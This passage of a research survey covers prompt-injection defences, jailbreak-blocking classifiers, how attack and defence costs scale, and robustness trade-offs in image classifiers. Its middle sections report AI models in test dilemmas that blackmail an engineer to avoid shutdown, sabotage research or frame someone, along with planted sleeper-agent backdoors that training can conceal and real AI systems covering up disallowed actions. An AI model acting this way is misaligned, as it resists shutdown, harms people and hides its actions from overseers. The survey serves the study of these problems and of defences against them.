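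SecAlign's published tests had shown good security and almost no loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a model with 70 billion weights and tested that model as an agent, the model often produced no reply. SecAlign's training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned the shortcut of ignoring whichever instruction came last, much as an image classifier can learn to recognize cows by the grass around them. In many agent tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request.

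Their remedy was to put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. They also had the original model write the training replies, so that training would not change its style for no reason. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tool use): tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
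| WASP (web browsing): tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP (following instructions): attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm: success of GCG attacks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo means little, because a model that writes nothing can't leak a passport number. The jump to 84.5% is also unusual, and seems to come from correcting this particular model's habit of often repeating tool calls or failing to make one. With Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

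The last row matters most for security. GCG adapts its wording to the model, unlike the other attacks, which use fixed wording, and it still succeeds almost half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has not solved prompt injection.

In one test, a model trained this way became better at handling text that happens to contain instructions, though one might expect it to become worse. When the researchers asked for paraphrases of commands, the trained model reworded 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

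### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried adversarial training on a commercial model. The team wrote many conversations in which the model used tools and had access to made-up private data. They ran automated attacks and kept the injected texts that succeeded. To get safe replies, they added a warning to the prompt, then used another model to discard any reply that obeyed the attacker or neglected the user's request. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacked conversations paired with these safe replies, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies it produces itself.

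The attacks in the test tried to steal a passport number through an email tool, which had appeared in training, or a calendar tool, which had not. Two of the search methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write ordinary sentences. Beam Search produces strings of random tokens. Each figure is the success rate of the best injected text that the method found:

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0, no defence | Gemini 2.5, trained |
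|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Training helped most against attacks that used random tokens and least against those written in fluent sentences, and one attack still worked almost every time. Besides having this training, Gemini 2.5 is more capable than the other model, and the team thinks this may have made it easier to manipulate with ordinary language.

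Before running these searches, the team tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections it had developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which alone would have made the model look far safer than the table does. But newly adapted attacks don't always do better than old ones. In earlier tests of eight other defences, they did at least as well in 16 of 24 cases. The old injections worked better in the other eight cases, where the researchers suspected that the defence had confused the search without protecting the model, much as hidden gradients do in image classifiers.

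Adding a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted text greatly reduced the success rate of the best TAP attack on the calendar, to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0. Combining the warning with the trained Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning closely matches this test, and it would hinder a user who wants the model to send a passport number to an airline.

### Separate models that check the conversation

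A developer can also train separate models to monitor a chat model without changing the chat model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which aims to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on many different requests. The developers list which kinds of content are forbidden and which are allowed, and language models generate training examples from this list. The developers then vary the examples through data augmentation and add many harmless conversations. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the reply as it appears and can stop it partway. When a new danger is discovered, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

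False alarms limit how strict such classifiers can be. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 harmful ones and interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its interruptions would be mistakes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a revised system with a lower false-positive rate. Its classifier reads the reply together with the rest of the conversation, because an attacker can disguise a harmful reply to look innocent by itself. To save computation, a lightweight check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computation. For example, if the first check used 1 unit of computation, the second used 100, and 5% of conversations were passed on, the average would be 6 units per conversation instead of 100. The system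 also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's activations. Its developers report robust protection against universal jailbreaks with little enough computation for a commercial product, but still list false alarms and disguised text as areas for improvement.

### Do larger models and more computation help?

A larger model is not necessarily harder to attack. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest film-review classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of words, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger versions of the chat model Qwen 2.5 took more computation to attack without becoming correspondingly harder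 to jailbreak. Google's team, which had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, likewise found that the models became much more capable without becoming similarly more resistant to injections. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

Model size helps more once adversarial training begins. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

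Howe and colleagues also asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep up with the defender. On the spam task, the attacker's computation A for a 2% success rate grew with the defender's computation D roughly as

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If the exponent s were 0.5, a developer who spent 100 times as much on adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. The exponent was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their spending. But larger models raised the attacker's cost at every level of defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it.

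This forecast extends a trend from spam classifiers far beyond the sizes tested. The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to repeat its computation. A developer runs the training once per model, while GCG in these tests needed a new search for every text. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could reuse it across texts, which would remove the developer's advantage.

### Is the field making progress?

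Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated most published defences for language models. In a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Javier Rando and three colleagues concluded that another decade of research might bring little real progress. They pointed out that researchers had spent ten years on small changes to images without solving the problem, even though it was exactly defined and errors were easy to count. They argued that the problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Researchers can therefore report success against weak attacks on a loosely defined task, and nobody can easily tell whether the next paper has improved on it.

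Howe and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of evaluation. Researchers can measure how quickly the attack success rate rises with the attacker's computation, rather than whether a defence survives today's best attack. They can then compare two defences even if both eventually fail. This works only for attacks that a program can run, so it doesn't measure how well a defence would withstand entirely new attacks that a person might devise.

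The complaint about definitions applies less to prompt injection, since a test can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email. Google's team also found no loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training, which removes one reason for developers to avoid it. The team doesn't claim that training will make a model immune, and recommends combining it with limits on what the agent can do, so that a successful injection causes less damage. This aim is more modest than the one Rando and colleagues had in mind, and it has better evidence behind it. The 94.6% result in the calendar test supports their doubts about training alone.

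### Good behaviour in situations without an attacker

A model can also behave badly when nobody is attacking it, if it meets a situation its training did not cover. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In a story where it controlled a company's email, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

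The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test. They then compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice. The last column gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
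|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training examples that showed only good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave the reasons for it. Training on conversations in which an AI gave advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma of its own.

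Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the rate with no additional training. The advantage therefore depended on the quality of the advice, not just on using conversations unlike the test.

In a separate set of automated audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test unreliable as a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem.

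Training on text that contains no conversations can also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. This is another case of underspecification, because the same good examples fit more than one set of values.

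The results come mostly from small and medium-sized Claude models and a limited set of tests, and other companies' models may respond differently. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the models, were less optimistic by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had to search through many datasets to find ones whose effects generalized.

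Improving a model's score on a known failure is becoming easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure and succeeded on all ten without reducing the models' abilities. Given the results with near-copies, a developer would still need separate tests to learn whether such gains extend beyond the benchmarks.

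### Can training teach a model to hide a behaviour?

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that the search finds. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models with a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

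Adversarial training could strengthen such a behaviour instead of removing it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt seems to come from 2024, and testers who don't know the trigger find a few prompts that happen to set it off. Training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those prompts. The loss falls if the model stops misbehaving altogether, but also if it comes to respond only to a more exact trigger. In the second case, the model looks safe because the testers' prompts no longer set off the behaviour, even though the real trigger still does.

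The experiment shows that passing the tests used in adversarial training is weak evidence that a behaviour has gone. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The result matters in practice even if models never develop such behaviour unaided, because attackers can plant triggers through training data.

Attacks on activations may help, because they don't require anyone to guess the trigger. The program can search for a change to the activations that produces the bad behaviour, then train the model against it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this made preference training much better at removing planted backdoors, even with an unknown trigger and only a vague description of the behaviour. They suggest that the method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues described, but the developer still has to know roughly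 what bad behaviour to look for. The method can also limit improvement in ordinary replies. For one backdoor, the score for those replies rose from 2.64 to 3.56 with preference training alone, but only to 3.08 with the attacks added.

Researchers can now rely less on a model's written reasoning to learn what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He also mentions real cases in which Claude and other AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Nobody planted that behaviour, though the incidents don't show that adversarial training caused it. Lindsey's team now spends more of its time on methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

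## What does robustness cost, and does one kind bring another?

Networks trained to resist attack usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Better training data has narrowed the gap, but researchers disagree about whether it can ever close.

### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed artificial data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number η times the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

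With η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, the average of the weak features is about 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, give or take 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can turn 0.03 into −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

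No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, an example of class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like an unaltered example of class −1 with a wrong one. An accurate classifier has to answer −1 to the unaltered example, so it gives the same answer, now wrong, to the attacked one. Only 5% of unaltered examples have a wrong strong feature, but 95% of attacked examples look like them. This gives the limit

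$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

More data can't help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of how the data are generated. But the limit depends on how often the strong feature is right. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and score 99.9% with or without the attack. Photographs may be closer to this case, since people can still recognise most of them after a small attack. Part of the gap on real images would then come from a shortage of examples. That would fit the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which synthetic images raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each.

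The conflict between accuracy and robustness can also be a matter of degree. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best possible classifiers for a family of artificial tasks. If the features are independent, with means μⱼ and variances σⱼ², the most accurate classifier weights each feature by μⱼ/σⱼ², and the most robust one by μⱼ/(σⱼ² + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's L2 budget.

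Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 7.5. It is right 96% of the time on clean inputs but only 27% of the time under an attack that can change the input by up to 0.58. The most robust classifier gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.29, and is right 88% of the time on clean inputs and 69% under the same attack. If both features were equally noisy, the two classifiers would weight them in the same proportions, and robustness would not lower clean accuracy. Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining can lower a simplified transformer's clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

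Another reply comes from Tianyu Pang and colleagues, who argued in a 2022 paper cited by Bunzel that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The usual definition requires the model to keep the original label after every permitted change, even one that makes the image look like another class. Theirs requires the model to give the right answer for the altered image.

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input of class +1 resembles inputs that nearly always belong to class −1. The correct answer would therefore become −1, and the conflict would disappear. Changing the correct answer makes sense when an attack turns a blurry cat into something that looks like a dog. It is less convincing when people would still give the original answer, because the attacker has then fooled the model.

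### What the leaderboard leaves out

The RobustBench leaderboard gives each model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with published results for ordinary models. The table gives average gaps in percentage points:

| Image set and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
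|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the ordinary model may have a better design or more data. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 models. The ImageNet results are the best evidence, since all 30 models there have an exact match. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 11 pairs of ImageNet models, where adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%.

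Even these matches don't isolate the effect of the attacks. The ordinary ImageNet figures come from an older training recipe, and a newer one might have widened the gap. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the robust models had extra training data, which probably narrowed it.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity budget averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98 models. Larger networks and more images can raise both clean accuracy and robustness. The trade-off between the two appears when a developer keeps the network and data fixed and puts more weight on stability, as when raising β in TRADES.

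Studies that compare different models can therefore reach opposite conclusions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet models were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy was about one third as large as for a model with 60% accuracy. But across 326 newer models, Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and resistance to attack tended to rise together.

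### Who bears the loss of accuracy?

An average loss of eight points could mean two points for trucks and fourteen for cats. Hesse and colleagues measured this unevenness with a class-balance score, which is higher when accuracy and confidence vary less between classes. Adversarial training lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.78 in the 11 pairs, roughly equivalent to the standard deviation between classes rising from 20 to 22 points. The evidence for this drop is moderate, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

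Part of this may reflect lower accuracy, since less accurate models were generally less balanced. The score also doesn't show which classes lost the most accuracy, and ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, so it provides little evidence about groups of people. Tocchetti and colleagues review two earlier studies that linked adversarial training to uneven accuracy. In one, adjusting the weight of each class during training reduced overall performance.

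### Does resistance to attack help with other changes?

Adversarial training has no consistent effect on accuracy with corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. Adversarial training raised this ratio from 0.12 to 0.52 for attacked images. For corrupted images, the ratio fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy on clean images also fell, so the models were right on roughly 46% of corrupted images, compared with 54% before.

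The ratio for drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles rose from 0.60 to 0.63. Hesse and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it isn't statistically significant either. The lower clean accuracy also more than cancels it out. Adversarial training did make the models rely more on shape. When an image combined one object's shape with another's texture, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 29% to 72%.

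A model that relies more on shape doesn't necessarily rely less on the background. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, cite earlier work by Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can strengthen shortcuts. Suppose an animal's shape gives a signal of 1, the background gives a signal of 3, and an attacker can reduce each by 0.5. The attack raises the background's strength from three times the shape's to five times, so training favours the background more. If the shape had the stronger signal, the attack would favour the shape instead.

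To find out when each outcome occurs, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one real feature and one shortcut. They used this classifier to attack the training data, trained a second classifier on the attacked data, and tested the second on data where the shortcut was right only half the time. When the shortcut was easier to learn and nearly always right in training, attacks made the second classifier more dependent on it. L-infinity attacks reduced this dependence when the shortcut was less reliable or the real feature was easier to learn, but L2 attacks brought no consistent improvement.

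Standard adversarial training gave similar results on the same kind of data. But it's hard to measure how learnable a feature is in real photographs, so developers can't use these findings to predict what will happen to a particular model.

### Does more ordinary data bring resistance to attack?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate. But larger models are usually trained on more data. When the researchers fitted data and model size together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 12.5 points.

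These "attacks" were colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions and artistic styles. None used a model's gradient to search for its weaknesses, so despite the title, the results mostly concern damaged images and unfamiliar appearances.

Hesse and colleagues, who did use gradient-based attacks, compared models trained on the standard ImageNet collection with similar ones trained on a larger version. For transformers, the larger collection raised the ratio for corrupted images from 0.69 to 0.75 and for unfamiliar styles from 0.61 to 0.69. The ratio for attacked images fell from 0.21 to 0.17, though the evidence for that drop is weak. Convolutional networks showed no significant change on any of the three. More data seems to help against attacks mainly when the training includes attacks.

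### Do stable weights make a model stable to new inputs?

The toy classifier from earlier sections shows that a model can tolerate changes to its weights much better than changes to its inputs. It has inputs of 1 and 0.1, weights of 1 and 5, and a score of 1.5. Changing each weight by 0.2 moves the score by at most 0.2 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.22. Changing each input by 0.2 can move it by as much as 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 1.2. The first figure depends on the size of the inputs and the second on the size of the weights.

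In a deep network the two are more closely related, because a change in one layer's weights alters the inputs to the next. The only direct evidence so far comes from Crawford and colleagues, whose training for stable weights helped against very small attacks but not against attacks at the usual limit of 8/255. No one has yet tested whether adversarial training on images protects a network against rounding or flipped bits.

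### One benchmark for several kinds of input

Most studies test one or two kinds of robustness. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) tested the same classifiers on clean, corrupted and attacked images, on objects from unknown classes, and on unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels. A classifier could reject an image if the highest probability it assigned to any class was below a threshold. Spratling set this threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of the clean images it classified correctly.

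For known classes, the classifier scores a point if it accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects one it would mislabel. For the other two kinds, it scores only by rejecting the image. Suppose it would label 50 of 100 attacked images correctly. If it accepts 45 of those and rejects 20 of the other 50, it scores 65%.

Spratling trained copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 using different methods. One of them, PixMix, blends the training images with intricate pictures such as fractals.

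| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown class | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 84.9% | 29.6% | 51.9% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |

The adversarially trained network did best on attacked images but accepted most of the meaningless ones. This is likely because such networks are less confident about clean images, so accepting 95% of the correct ones requires a low threshold, which also lets in more of everything else. The network trained with PixMix had the highest average and did best on corrupted, unknown-class and unrecognisable images, but it had almost no resistance to attacks.

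Without the option to reject inputs, adversarially trained models had slightly higher accuracy on corrupted images on CIFAR-10 (75.7%, up from 74.6%) but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 (47.3%, down from 49.7%). Noise training raised accuracy from nearly zero to 38.0% against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, but only to 4.1% against L-infinity attacks.

Leading models showed similar weaknesses. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to set the 2024 record scored 86.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images but 21.2% on unrecognisable ones. It has 366 million weights, yet its average of 69.1% was below that of the PixMix network, which has about 11 million. A network trained against L2 attacks had the highest average, 77.4%. The weakness on unrecognisable images is not universal. On ImageNet, two networks trained against L-infinity attacks rejected more than 95% of these images, though they scored less than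 47% on unknown classes.

Spratling goes too far in suggesting that much recent work on adversarial robustness may have been wasted. The average behind that suggestion gives scrambled pixels as much weight as ordinary photographs, and few users need that balance. The scores on attacked images are also probably too high, because the attack was designed only to change the label, not to make the network confident in the wrong one.

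### Robust models still don't see as people do

A model that ignores tiny changes might be expected to sort images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet models: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The researchers made images on which two of the models confidently disagreed. If model f should see a lion (A) and model g a golden retriever (B), the program looks for an image x that minimises

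$$-\ln f(A\mid x)-\ln g(B\mid x)$$

The method adjusted 130 numbers that control an image generator trained on ImageNet, because changing pixels directly often produces patterns that people can't recognise. It made 22 candidates at a time and used the best ones to guide the next batch. The researchers kept 1,008 images, and 60 people each chose between the two labels for 168 of them.

The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each model, tested on images designed around it, agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because whenever two models disagree, a person's answer can match only one of them. But in the researchers' simulations, a model that classified images as people do reached about 86%. None of the four models stood out, even on images that every participant labelled the same way.

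The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often.

Reznik and colleagues didn't include ordinary networks, so their results don't show that adversarial training makes models less like people. They cite earlier work with small images in which people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network rather than an ordinary one. Hesse and colleagues measured a greater reliance on shape, which also suggests that adversarial training makes models more like people. But adversarial training constrains a model's answers only near its training photographs, and many of the generated images are far from any photograph.

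### Which methods help with which changes?

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Mixed" covers conflicting results and results with no clear effect, and "untested" means none of the studies measured the effect separately. No cell is marked "harms", because the evidence for harm to another kind of robustness is too weak or depends too much on the data.

| Training method | Deliberate attack | Faulty or noisy data | Changed surroundings | Altered weights |
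|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images | helps | mixed | mixed | untested |
| Random noise added to images | mixed | helps | untested | untested |
| Varied augmentation (AugMix, PixMix) | mixed | helps | untested | untested |
| Group DRO | untested | untested | mixed | untested |
| Larger and more varied training data | mixed | mixed | helps | untested |
| Random noise added to weights | untested | untested | untested | helps |
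| Sharpness-aware minimisation and similar methods | mixed | untested | untested | helps |
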